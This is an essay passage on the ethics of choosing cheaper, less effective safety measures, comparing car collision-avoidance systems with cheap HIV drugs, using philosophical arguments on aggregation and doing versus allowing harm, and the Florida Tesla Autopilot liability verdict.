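The argument applies to tests as well as drugs. *The Case for Resource Sensitivity* (Persad and Emanuel, 2017) describes a doctor who screens women for cervical cancer in Chicago and in Botswana. In Chicago she sends cell samples to a laboratory for two tests. In Botswana she applies acetic acid, which makes precancerous patches visible, and freezes any that look suspicious. The cheaper method needs no laboratory and gives an immediate result, so no patient drops out while waiting for one. It may therefore do better in Botswana than a comparison in Chicago would suggest.

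Critics call this a double standard. Persad and Emanuel agree that it would be one if doctors assumed that patients in poor countries were different, as people did when they claimed that Africans couldn't take HIV pills on schedule. Persad and Emanuel defend different treatment only where the same money would do more good if spent on something else. Britain can reasonably pay for infertility treatment because its patients already get essential medicines, but in Nigeria the same spending would use money needed for essential medicines that many people still lack.

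Persad and Emanuel apply this argument mainly to differences between countries. Within one country, they think, appeals to solidarity are stronger and might justify a single standard even if it led to somewhat worse health. So the argument applies more easily to cheap cars in India than to two buyers at the same American dealership.

### Utility, equality and priority on the road

The principle of utility favors the system that saves more lives in total, which is System A on a budget of $500 million and System B on $2 billion. Persad and Emanuel accept that the more expensive treatment is sometimes the better value. The case for stopping at the cheaper option is weaker for cars than for HIV, because a patient on stavudine usually survives, whereas a fleet fitted with System A still has 70 of the 100 deaths it would have had without it.

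Equality depends on how risk is spread across cars. Per 100,000 cars, 10 people a year die with no system, 7 with A and 4 with B. Spending $500 million on A would put it in every car, so all of them would have a rate of 7. Spending the same amount on B would equip only a quarter of cars, which would have a rate of 4 while the rest stayed at 10. A is clearly the more equal choice here, for the reason Persad and Emanuel give.

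The result changes when nobody has to go without. Suppose the law requires A on every car and richer buyers pay extra for B. Those buyers then have a risk of 4 and everyone else has a risk of 7. That gap is smaller than it would be with no law, but requiring B on every car would remove it. Persad and Emanuel compare the cheap treatment with no treatment, whereas a government that can regulate every new car could also require the better system for everyone. Buyers of used cars would gain the most from this, because their protection depends on what somebody else chose to pay for ten years earlier.

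Giving priority to the worst off is harder because "worst off" can mean the people at the highest risk or the people with the least money. Untreated HIV patients in poor countries are usually both. On the road, a taxi driver who works nights may have a much higher risk than a pensioner with an old car and a lower income.

Giving priority to the people most at risk can mean saving fewer people. John (2014) examines this conflict, named after the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*. Suppose a tenth of the cars account for 20 of the 100 deaths, and the budget is $200 million. Fitting B to those cars saves 12 lives a year, while fitting A to them and 300,000 others saves 14. But A leaves the riskiest cars with 14 deaths per 100,000, while B brings them down to 8, slightly below the rest of the fleet. Reducing their risk this much might justify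 two extra deaths a year, at least if the people at high risk didn't choose that risk.

Pedestrians have a stronger claim, since they get none of the convenience of the car and have no say in its equipment. Suppose 20 of the 100 baseline deaths are pedestrians, and A, which works poorly in the dark, would prevent 2 of those deaths while B would prevent 10. On every car, A would still prevent 30 deaths in total and B 60. With a $1 billion budget, the plans compare as follows.

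| Plan | Lives saved a year | Of whom pedestrians | Gap between cars (deaths per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on every car, $500 million unspent | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| B on half the cars, nothing on the rest | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| B on a third, A on the rest | 40 | 4.7 | 3 |

Each plan is the best by one measure. *The Pluralism of Coherent Approaches to Global Health* (2017), by the philosopher Alex John London, is one of three replies printed with the 2017 paper. It argues that the three values may not be the only relevant ones, and that they conflict so often that nobody can tell which policies they rule out. The values do conflict in the table, but most ways of weighing them would select the mix. Choosing the first plan for equality, so that nobody has a better car than anyone else, would leave ten more people dead a year and protect pedestrians the least. Choosing the second over the third would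 save one more pedestrian every three years but lose about ten people in cars every year.

### Whether the better option stays expensive

The other two replies object to the way Persad and Emanuel pose the question. According to the Hastings Center (2017), which published the exchange, Paul Ndebele, director of the Medical Research Council of Zimbabwe, would ask what has to happen for poor countries to get the more effective treatments. His reply, *Standards of Care in Global Health* (2017), suggests that the ethics of cheaper care may be a real question only in wealthy nations, where someone has a choice to make.

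Marlink (2017), a doctor who worked in Botswana during the AIDS crisis of the late 1990s, accepts in *Urgently Creating the Better in Global Health* that cheaper treatment is right in some places and times. But he worries that once it has eased the emergency, complacency can set in and "the good may become the enemy of the better". He wants urgent improvement to be the goal from the start.

The price of HIV drugs since then is a fairly good test of both objections. In 2000 a basic treatment cost more than $10,000 a person a year, according to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2016). The Star's *High price of HIV drugs* (2013) reported that the best price for a daily pill containing tenofovir had fallen from $172 to $139 in a year. By 2016 the lowest price of a recommended treatment was $100. Persad and Emanuel's figure of $150 came from 2013, so it was already out of date when their first paper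 appeared.

The price kept falling while the treatment got better. Dolutegravir, a newer drug that works faster and has fewer side effects, replaced one of the pill's ingredients. i-Base's *First-line ART drops below US $45 a year for low-income countries* gives an earlier ceiling price of about $75 a year for the new combination. The Global Fund (2023), which buys medicines for poorer countries, then bought it for less than $45, and MSF's *Antiretroviral Prices in 2023* (2024) gives a lowest price of $37. The better treatment now costs less than Persad and Emanuel's figure for stavudine, so the trade-off they wrote about has disappeared.

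That supports Ndebele's choice of question, but it doesn't show that refusing stavudine would have been right in the meantime. According to *The Medical Cost Pandemic* (Persad, 2015), stavudine cost $0.036 a unit in 2009 and tenofovir $0.280, almost eight times as much, and more than three quarters of patients in developing countries were taking stavudine. Insisting on tenofovir that year would have left many of them without treatment until its price fell years later.

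The patients on the cheaper drug may also have helped bring the price down. MSF's *Untangling the Web* mainly credits competition between makers of generic drugs, and those companies needed millions of customers. Funders that buy in bulk also helped. Persad and Emanuel note that more demand normally raises prices in the short run, and that the effect of demanding the best drug has to be studied case by case. With HIV drugs, demand, competition and pressure from campaigners all grew at once, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

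The price did not fall everywhere, either. MSF's *Untangling the Web* (2020) found that dolutegravir cost $1,825 a person a year in China, almost 30 times the generic price, because the licence for generic versions excluded Chinese patients. Chinese factories were making the generic drug for export at the time. UNAIDS's *Evidence reveals cross-country price variation for the procurement of HIV treatment* (2026) still reports large differences between countries, especially for the drugs patients need when their first treatment fails.

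Marlink's fear of permanence came true for some diseases but not others. WHO officials warned in 2009 against a permanent two-tier system of HIV care, and by 2023 about 19 million people in low-income countries were taking the new pill. In 1997, WHO recommended a cheap drug combination with dangerous side effects for bacterial meningitis in developing countries, then replaced it in 2005 once the safer drug was available as a low-cost generic. But phenobarbital, an old epilepsy drug that can sedate adults and make children hyperactive, was still a first-line treatment in developing countries when Persad and Emanuel wrote. HIV patients had far more campaigners and large funders behind them than people with epilepsy did. A cheap option seems most likely to become permanent when nobody with money or influence keeps asking for the better one.

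Some campaigners go further and refuse the cheaper option to force down the price of the better one. MSF turned down millions of donated vaccines because it objected to the donors' pricing. Persad and Emanuel call it manipulative to withhold treatment from people who never agreed to take part in a protest. Sellers might lower their prices, but they might also decide not to sell at all.

This objection is much weaker for cars. A drug company can leave a small country, and patients there then get nothing. A carmaker that wants to sell in the United States can't avoid an American safety rule by leaving the system out, so new-car buyers would still get a safety system if a regulator banned A. Some people will keep their old cars longer, but that effect is small at the prices in the example.

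### Turning the objection into options

Some people say we can do both, and Persad and Emanuel respond by asking where the extra money would come from. In an aid budget, the money for a better drug usually comes out of another patient's care. The $1,500 a family pays for B instead of A would mostly have gone on ordinary spending, so no other road user loses protection. People therefore have to choose between a cheaper option for many and a better one for a few less often in road safety than in medicine, though that depends on who is choosing.

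A government can subsidise B. Paying the full $1,500 difference on a million cars costs $1.5 billion, but most safety regulators have no money for this and need the legislature to approve the spending. A carmaker can use profits from its expensive models to sell B below cost on its cheap ones, until a rival undercuts it by leaving B out. A charity that can work anywhere has better uses for the money. At $37 a year, $1,500 buys one person about 40 years of HIV drugs, while the upgrade adds less than a week of healthy life per car.

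A charity can do more by guaranteeing sales. Lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, prevents nearly all HIV infections. Devex's *HIV prevention drug lenacapavir is about to get cheaper in 2027* describes how the Gates Foundation promised an Indian manufacturer upfront funding and a minimum volume of sales, which should bring the price to $40 a person a year. The guarantee costs little if enough buyers appear. The deal covers 120 countries and territories, and MSF (2025) welcomed it but objected that it excludes some low- and middle-income countries. A charity that wanted safer roads in a poor country could similarly guarantee the first large order of a good sensor.

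Only a legislature or regulator can require B on all cars, and in the United States the standard has to be practicable. A carmaker can make B standard on its own models, and if it expects to lose customers, it can lobby for a rule that puts the same cost on its rivals. A charity can petition for such a rule, as consumer groups did for automatic braking in 2016.

Requiring B takes a choice away from buyers, and some with low incomes would reasonably prefer to have A and keep the $1,500. Persad and Emanuel quote a similar point from Senator Ted Kennedy, who argued in 1986 that Americans would be arrogant to deny other countries a drug because it would be considered too risky at home. The argument is strong for a system that protects only the buyer, but much weaker for pedestrian detection, where the buyer keeps the $1,500 and pedestrians bear the risk.

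If B isn't ready or is still too expensive, a regulator can accept A until a stated model year and only B after that. This saves more lives than having neither system while waiting for B, unless it delays B too long. The date has to be hard to move, and NHTSA is already proposing to move the one for its braking standard. The regulator could also tie the change to price, making B compulsory some time after it costs less than a set amount, which would resemble what WHO did for meningitis. A carmaker acting alone can fit A now and install the wiring and computer that B will need, but buyers can't rely much on its promise to add B later unless they can enforce it. A charity can make a date for B a condition of paying for A.

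Anyone with a single budget for many vehicles can also mix the two systems, as the best plan for $1 billion does. Carmakers already mix them by making A standard and B optional, but this puts B on the cars of people who can pay for it, and they are often not the people at most risk. A regulator can do better by requiring B on taxis and delivery vans, which drive the most miles, and A on everything else.

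Some choices really are forced. A carmaker with thin margins, no subsidy and no rule binding its competitors may have to choose between putting A on every car this year and putting B on a few. Persad and Emanuel's argument applies well to that company, provided it does put A on every car, but badly to a government that could require B and cites the cost limit as its reason not to.

### Whether the numbers should count at all

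Everything so far assumes that saving more people is better, other things being equal. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies this. In his example, a drug can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek sees no duty to save the five. He would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an equal chance of living. He argues that a death is a loss to the person who dies, and nobody suffers the loss of five lives, so there is no larger loss to prevent.

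Taurek also argues from what you may do for yourself or a friend. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, restates the argument as a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another's arm. If the second stranger may save his own arm, and we ought to do the same as he ought to, then we have no duty to save the life. Parfit rejects the second premise because the arm is the stranger's own, while we would give up nothing by saving the life. The same reply applies to car safety, where a buyer may spend her money on protecting her own family first, but a regulator can't use that reason to favor some lives over others.

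T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), tried to justify saving the greater number without adding people's claims together. In his theory, contractualism, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that allow it, and people can object only on their own behalf. If we can save only one of two people, their claims tie. If another person joins one side and we still toss a coin, she can object that we are treating her as if she weren't there. Her claim breaks the tie, so we should save the larger group. Critics reply that her claim has an effect only in combination with the claim of the person she joined, which looks like adding claims together.

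Scanlon had good reason not to simply add up people's claims. In one of his examples, a worker at a television station is suffering electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many viewers there are. Later philosophers have looked for a rule that gives this result but still tells us to save five people rather than one. Under one family of such rules, the Relevance View, claims add up only if each is serious enough to compare with the strongest claim on the other side. Saving many people's legs might therefore outweigh saving a life, but sparing viewers an interrupted match could not, however many there were. Van Gils, in a thesis on Scanlon's theory, argues that every version of this view works only when there are at most two competing groups.

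That limit matters for NHTSA's braking standard, which affects people who would otherwise die, a much larger number who would otherwise be injured, and millions of buyers who would each pay about $23. The agency converts all of these effects into money and adds them, which is full aggregation. The Relevance View is hard to apply to three groups, and without any adding up it is hard to say why a buyer's $23 should ever count against a life.

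The comparison between A and B is simpler because everyone who might die faces the same kind of loss, so the rules that restrict adding up small harms don't apply. Scanlon's tie-breaking argument and the Relevance View both favor the system that saves more people, and only Taurek disagrees.

Even Taurek's objection mostly goes away when nobody knows who will be saved. With $500 million and cars of equal risk, putting A on every car leaves each with a risk of 7 deaths per 100,000. If B goes to a random quarter of the cars, each owner has a one in four chance of a risk of 4 and a three in four chance of a risk of 10, which averages 8.5. Tossing a coin between the two plans gives 7.75. Every owner does best with A judging only by her own chances, so nobody has to add one person's life to another's.

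Taurek discusses a similar case, in which a captain has to choose between rescuing a large group of islanders and a small one. The islanders bought the boat together and have a policy for its use. Taurek accepts that the captain should follow a policy of saving the larger group, because each islander had reason to agree to it in advance. A road safety budget seems much like the boat, since everybody's taxes fund it.

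Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, builds a general theory on this idea. In one of his examples, a virus would kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a limp. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but it may be the better choice for every child before anyone knows who will die. Rüger objects that judging only by chances in advance has troubling results, such as giving known victims priority over unknown ones in principle, and prefers to judge by how people's lives turn out. The two approaches mostly give the same answer when comparing A with B, since the worst outcome is death either way and A leads to fewer deaths.

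The agreement depends on people not knowing which group they are in, and in practice many do know. A rich buyer's risk is 4 per 100,000 with B and 7 with A, so she is worse off by 3 if A is chosen. An owner who would get A but not B is worse off by the same amount if B is chosen, because his risk is 10 instead of 7. The two complaints are the same size, so Taurek's question arises again. Scanlon would favor A because three owners lose under B for every one who loses under A. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off would also favor A, because the owner with nothing starts from a higher risk.

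People who regularly walk along unlit roads also know their position, and B on a few cars can be better for them than A on all cars. When it is, the regulator can't justify A to them as good for each person in advance, and has to compare their loss with other people's instead. As insurers and researchers get better at predicting who will die on which roads, more people will be in this situation.

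## When the cheaper system itself causes deaths

System A kills some people who would have lived without it. With $500 million to spend on the fleet of a million cars, a carmaker or regulator can fit A to every car, which prevents 34 deaths a year and causes 4. The same money fits System B to a quarter of the cars, which prevents 15.25 deaths a year and causes 0.25, or one every four years. A saves a net 15 more lives a year than B. But many people would object more to the 4 deaths A causes than to 4 deaths it failed to prevent, because those 4 people die from something the maker added to the car.

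### How heavily a caused death must count

Suppose a caused death counts w times as much as a prevented one. The two choices tie when

34 − 4w = 15.25 − 0.25w

which gives w = 5. Anyone who gives caused deaths less weight than that should choose A. A smaller budget doesn't change the figure, because it shrinks both sides equally. At $1 billion, the mix of A and B ties with B alone at the same weight.

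At weights above 8.5, A is worse than no system at all. So someone who prefers B to A, but would still fit A if B didn't exist, must use a weight between 5 and 8.5. It is hard to think of an argument for a weight in so narrow a range. Early airbags saved about 30 people for each one they killed, so they would have been worth fitting at any weight up to 30.

The tie at a weight of five also depends on how many deaths A prevents and how many it causes, and that split is the hardest thing to measure. If A prevented 32 deaths and caused 2, its net effectiveness would still be 30%, but the two systems would tie at a weight of 9.6. If it prevented 36 and caused 6, they would tie at 3.6.

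Any extra weight given to deaths the system causes has to come from a moral difference between killing people and failing to save them. These deaths also frighten other drivers into switching their systems off, and investigators probably miss a few. The way to allow for both problems is to estimate the extra deaths and add them to the count, rather than give each death more weight.

### Doing harm and allowing it

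According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot held that someone does harm by starting a harmful sequence of events, or by keeping it going when it would have stopped. Someone who removes a barrier to the sequence, or stands by, only allows harm. Foot thought doing harm was harder to justify because the right not to suffer interference is stronger than the right to be helped. Warren Quinn argued that it should be stronger because, if other people could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would not really be his.

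James Rachels challenged the distinction with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Quinn replied that the distinction is about how much it takes to justify an act, and that an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to save can be equally bad. If Quinn is right, Rachels's cases don't settle the choice between A and B, because that choice depends on whether saving 34 lives justifies causing 4 deaths.

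On Foot's account, the deaths A causes look like doing harm. If the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and someone dies when a van runs into the car, the maker's product started the sequence. The deaths A fails to prevent look like allowing harm, because a driver or pedestrian started those sequences.

The case is harder when drivers trust a system and stop watching the road. The system doesn't start the crash, but it reduces the attention that would have prevented it. Foot would probably call this allowing harm. Jeff McMahan thinks that removing a barrier to harm counts as merely allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it. Carmakers don't provide drivers' attention, so on his account they may do harm by reducing it.

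Two thought experiments suggest how much extra weight people give to killing. In one, by Frances Kamm, you are driving five people to hospital for treatment they need to survive, and one person is blocking the road. Most people think it would be wrong to run that person over, so they weight a killing at more than five deaths they fail to prevent. In the trolley problem, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Most people think this is permissible, so here they weight a killing at no more than five. A weight of five for A is therefore too low if A resembles the hospital drive and too high if it resembles the trolley.

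Selling A seems closer to the trolley case. Kamm's driver can see exactly whom he would kill, but a carmaker has no particular victim in mind. The maker also acts whichever system it sells, and B kills people too, so a complete ban on doing harm would rule out B and airbags as well as A. Still, A kills four people who would have lived, while saving 34 who would have died. The person on the side track would also have lived if the bystander hadn't acted.

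Charlotte Franziska Unruh argues that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the act raises somebody's risk beforehand. She is replying to Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, who objected that the ordinary distinction between doing and allowing harm would leave us paralysed, because nearly everything we do may cause some unforeseeable death in the far future. If A lowers everyone's risk, then on her view the 4 deaths it causes need no extra weight.

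The distinction has stranger results for driverless cars, because the car itself hits the people it fails to notice. Suppose the car causes every death that remains, and each counts as five. A car twice as safe as human drivers would replace 100 deaths that they cause with 50 of its own, which would count as 250. It would have to be five times as safe for the two totals to be equal. The Chinese survey on self-driving cars found that people demanded four to five times the safety of a human driver, so they may have been applying something like this distinction. Woollard argues in *The New Trolley Problem* that the distinction doesn't apply to driverless cars in simply the same way as it does to human drivers. How it applies to the people who design and use the cars depends partly on conventions that nobody has settled yet.

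### Better odds for everyone

Putting A on every car improves the chances of survival for anyone at average risk, even counting the deaths A causes. If people can object only on the basis of their own chances, as Frick proposes, nobody has a complaint beforehand, and the 4 people who die have lost a gamble that was in their interest.

As Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon originally took the other approach, letting people object to how their lives would turn out. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James (2012) describes a dilemma. If people can object to outcomes, most public policies become difficult to justify, since they create risks that will harm somebody. If people can object only to their chances, it becomes unclear how contractualism differs from adding up costs and benefits. Allowing objections to outcomes is less of a problem for A than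 for most policies, because people die whichever system the maker chooses.

Pedestrians also have not consented to A, even if it improves their odds. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would surely agree, but must ask a conscious one. Nobody can ask every pedestrian about a braking system, but a legislature can decide on their behalf, which gives a regulator's choice of A some authority that a carmaker's choice lacks.

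The bigger problem is that A may not reduce everyone's risk. Suppose 20,000 motorcyclists share the roads with the fleet, and 3 of the 100 baseline deaths are theirs. A prevents 1 of those deaths, but 2 other riders die when they hit cars that A has braked for no reason. Motorcyclists' deaths rise from 3 to 4 a year, and their risk rises from 15 to 20 per 100,000. Everyone else's risk falls from 9.7 to 6.6. A still saves 30 lives on balance, but no rider could have agreed to it out of self-interest.

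Frick's approach compares complaints one person at a time. A raises each rider's risk by 5 per 100,000, while leaving it out would deny each driver a reduction of only 3.1, so the riders' objection is stronger and A is unacceptable. If there were 100,000 riders instead of 20,000, the same extra death would raise each rider's risk by only 1, and A would be acceptable. It seems odd for the decision to depend on how many people share one extra death. Adding up lives avoids that problem but gives riders no special protection. Suikkanen prefers a middle view that counts both the harms that actually happen and the risks people live with.

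Early airbags were a real case of a safety system causing deaths, since they raised the risk for children in the front seat while lowering it for most adults. A second vaccine example from Frick has the same structure. One vaccine is certain to fail for 1,000 children with a known genetic trait, while the alternative saves every child but leaves each with a limp. Nobody can tell the 1,000 that their chances were good, so each one's objection to dying outweighs any other child's objection to a limp.

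Before anyone knew that airbags were killing children, a maker could honestly have said that airbags improved everyone's chances. This defence depends on what people know, so a maker could keep using it by not finding out whom its system kills. It is therefore valid only for makers who investigate those deaths.

### The letters in the Lancet

A similar dispute arose among doctors after Persad and Emanuel defended cheaper, more toxic drugs for poor countries. In a March 2017 reply in the Lancet, James Smith and Tammam Aloudat of MSF argued that giving patients a worse treatment conflicts with a doctor's duties to do good and not do harm. They accepted that a doctor in an acute emergency may have to do the most good for the most people, but said that applying this reasoning to a shortage that lasts for years leads people to accept the shortage as inevitable.

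Emanuel and Persad (2017), in *Dilemmas in Access to Medicines*, answered that the duties to do good and to avoid harm both support providing the cheaper drug. It does more good than leaving patients untreated, and refusing to give it for fear of side effects is like refusing to operate for fear of hurting the patient, which they called a "dereliction of duty". They added that choices between spending priorities would remain even if global health funding grew enormously. They also found it odd that Smith and Aloudat had described providing the cheaper drugs as complicity in profiteering, since those drugs are usually less profitable generics.

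The surgery comparison fits HIV drugs well, because the drug keeps alive the same patient who suffers its side effects, and that patient can refuse it. The comparison also fits fairly well for a driver who buys A, knows what it does and can switch it off.

This argument is weaker for a pedestrian, who never chose A, can't switch it off and probably doesn't know which cars have it. If A lowers her risk, the maker can still say that she gains on balance, as a surgical patient does, but a surgeon has to ask the patient first and the maker never asked her. If A raises her risk, the maker is putting her in more danger to protect other people.

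Smith and Aloudat's point about long shortages also applies to carmakers. A carmaker that fits A because B is unavailable this year faces something like an emergency, but that excuse no longer holds ten years later, after B has become cheap.

### What a court counts

American courts don't weigh the people a system saves against the person it kills. When someone hurt by a product sues its maker, Florida has two tests for whether the design was defective. The first is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and whether leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". A maker need not sell the safest possible design, so A isn't defective just because B exists. A maker can also argue that the alternative would have cost too much or created new dangers. But if a jury finds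 A defective, the maker can't reduce the damages by showing that A saved 34 other people.

The best-known recent case involves Tesla's Autopilot and is described in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like this one. The software had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months, and each time he could turn the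 feature back on by shifting into park and then back into drive.

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. Judge Beth Bloom ruled in June 2025 that a jury could find otherwise, because an event can have more than one cause and McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already limited its system to suitable roads. Federal crash investigators recommended such limits to six carmakers in 2017, and Tesla didn't reply.

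The order also quotes Musk's claim that about half a million people would have been saved if Autopilot were available everywhere. This is the argument from total lives, but it appears in the order among Tesla's public statements about its cars and did not reduce what the company owed.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla about one-third responsible, making it liable for $42.6 million of the $129 million in compensation, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general backed the company and that a state bill to limit manufacturers' liability died in committee in March. In July the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that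 the company had done nothing to deserve punishment. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

The damages could fall substantially on appeal. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensation, and the two sides disagree about whether to apply that cap to the full $129 million in compensation or to Tesla's $42.6 million share. Using Tesla's share, the punitive award would be capped at $127.7 million. Business groups also argue that the constitution may limit punitive damages to the same amount as Tesla's share of the compensation, which would cut the total from $243 million to about $85 million.

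The case also gives pedestrians some protection that the argument from consent does not. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, it was the first Autopilot trial with a third-party victim. Benavides Leon's family could sue even though she had not agreed to anything.

### What this does to the choice between A and B

To see the incentive, suppose the maker pays an average of $10 million for each death its system causes, as could happen if one family in four won about $40 million, close to Tesla's share of the compensation. Suppose it also pays $10 million for one in ten of the deaths that B would have prevented but A doesn't, because drivers with A expected it to brake. A maker that fits no system is assumed to pay nothing. These are the costs per car over 15 years.

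| | No system | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the system | $0 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Damages for caused deaths | $0 | $600 | $150 |
| Damages for missed deaths | $0 | $405 | $0 |
| Total | $0 | $1,505 | $2,150 |
| Value of the net lives saved | $0 | $6,390 | $12,780 |

Liability cuts the cost gap between A and B from $1,500 to $645, which gives the maker a stronger reason to choose B. But it also raises the cost of fitting either system. If buyers decide, and uptake falls with price as assumed earlier, passing these costs on would cut A's uptake from 40% to about 23% and B's from 15% to 12.5%. The number of lives saved each year would fall from 12 to 7 for A and from 9 to 7.5 for B, putting B ahead.

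In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance at all, because nobody claimed that every car needed the features Tesla left out. They call this an "innovation tax". They are right that a maker is liable for the deaths its system causes and gets no credit in court for the ones it prevents. A mandate removes much of the problem, because no maker can then avoid liability by leaving the system out.

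But the verdict is weak evidence about cheap sensors. One plaintiffs' expert wanted Tesla to disable the steering feature for a week after three forced disengagements, and to keep Autopilot off roads it wasn't designed for. Those are mostly software changes that would have cost far less than the $1,500 difference between A and B. The brief's argument about automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane is stronger, since that could cause more unnecessary braking.

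Liability also gives the maker a reason to improve A. On the figures in the table, it would pay up to $300 a car to halve the deaths A causes. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models this kind of incentive. The maker of driverless cars chooses how good its sensors are, human drivers choose how careful to be, and a court divides crash losses by comparing each side's care with a standard. In the model, human drivers may take less care once they think the roads are safer, so the liability rule has to keep both sides careful. The model takes the share of driverless cars on the road as given, however, so its crash calculations don't show how many people go without a car because good sensors cost too much.

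### When selling is wrong, and when driving is

Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that it is unethical to sell driverless cars while they are no safer than human drivers. Once the cars reduce the risk to third parties, they argue, it becomes unethical for people to drive themselves, because a human driver is then like a drunk robot.

The first threshold rules out selling a car that is currently less safe than a human driver in the hope that it will improve with experience. Koopman also opposes such sales. A driverless car as safe as A would pass on average, but the motorcyclists in the example could fairly ask why the average is the right test.

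The second threshold is about third parties, who never chose the risk. A person may accept extra danger for herself, but she may not impose it on people crossing the road. The same reasoning can eventually apply to A. With A on every car, 70 people die each year, compared with 40 with B on every car. If human drivers become unacceptable once a safer machine exists, then cars with A should become unacceptable once B is within reach, because they kill 1.75 times as many people.

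A ban would be hard on people who can't afford the better car. Sparrow and Howard answer that driverless technology can help create a universal public transport system. That seems plausible in a city, but it would take much longer in the countryside, where many people have no alternative to their own car. Until they have another way to travel, banning A could push some of them back to older cars without any system.

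### What a maker that chooses A owes

A maker that chooses A should tell buyers what it does badly. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that the failure-to-warn claim survived partly because drivers might have trouble finding Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. The business groups reply that extra warnings lead people to ignore all warnings. A few facts on the sales sheet would avoid that, such as the share of deaths A prevents, how often it brakes unnecessarily and whether it works in the dark. The name matters too, since NHTSA concluded that "Autopilot" leads drivers to expect too much.

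Disclosure to buyers doesn't protect pedestrians and motorcyclists, so the maker also owes them monitoring. It should investigate every death involving a car with A and publish its findings separately for each group that might be worse off. Tesla's software recorded McGee's 23 lockouts, but the company didn't change his behaviour, give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the feature. A maker that ignores such records is in a worse position, both morally and in front of a jury, than one that never had them.

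A maker that finds a fault has to repair it, even when the money could save more people elsewhere. Suppose a fix costs $100 a car, or $100 million for the fleet, and prevents all 4 deaths a year that the fault causes. The same money would put A on 200,000 cars in another fleet and save 6 lives. The philosopher Nathan Hanna describes someone who has poisoned a teapot and can either warn the person about to drink from it or save five people from drowning. Most people think the poisoner has to give the warning. If they are right, the repair comes first, and a maker should set money aside for it when it sells the car. Repairs can also fall short. Tesla recalled its cars to strengthen Autopilot's safeguards, but NHTSA later noted 20 more crashes and opened an investigation into whether the recall was adequate.

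A should meet a minimum standard before the maker sells it. The standard could require a system to prevent at least five deaths for each one it causes, which A does, and to leave no identifiable group at higher risk, which A fails to do in the motorcyclist example. The maker might then make A less quick to brake. If that halved the caused deaths to 2 and cut the prevented deaths from 34 to 31, A would save a net 29 lives instead of 30. B on a quarter of the cars would then be the better choice only if a caused death counted more than nine times as much as a prevented one, up from five. Adjusting A in this way would reduce caused deaths while saving one fewer life in total, whereas choosing B would save 15 fewer.

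A regulator has to set the minimum safety standard, because a manufacturer that meets it voluntarily can lose sales to competitors that don't. The standard also has to include tests for the people most likely to be harmed, which the early airbag standard failed to do.
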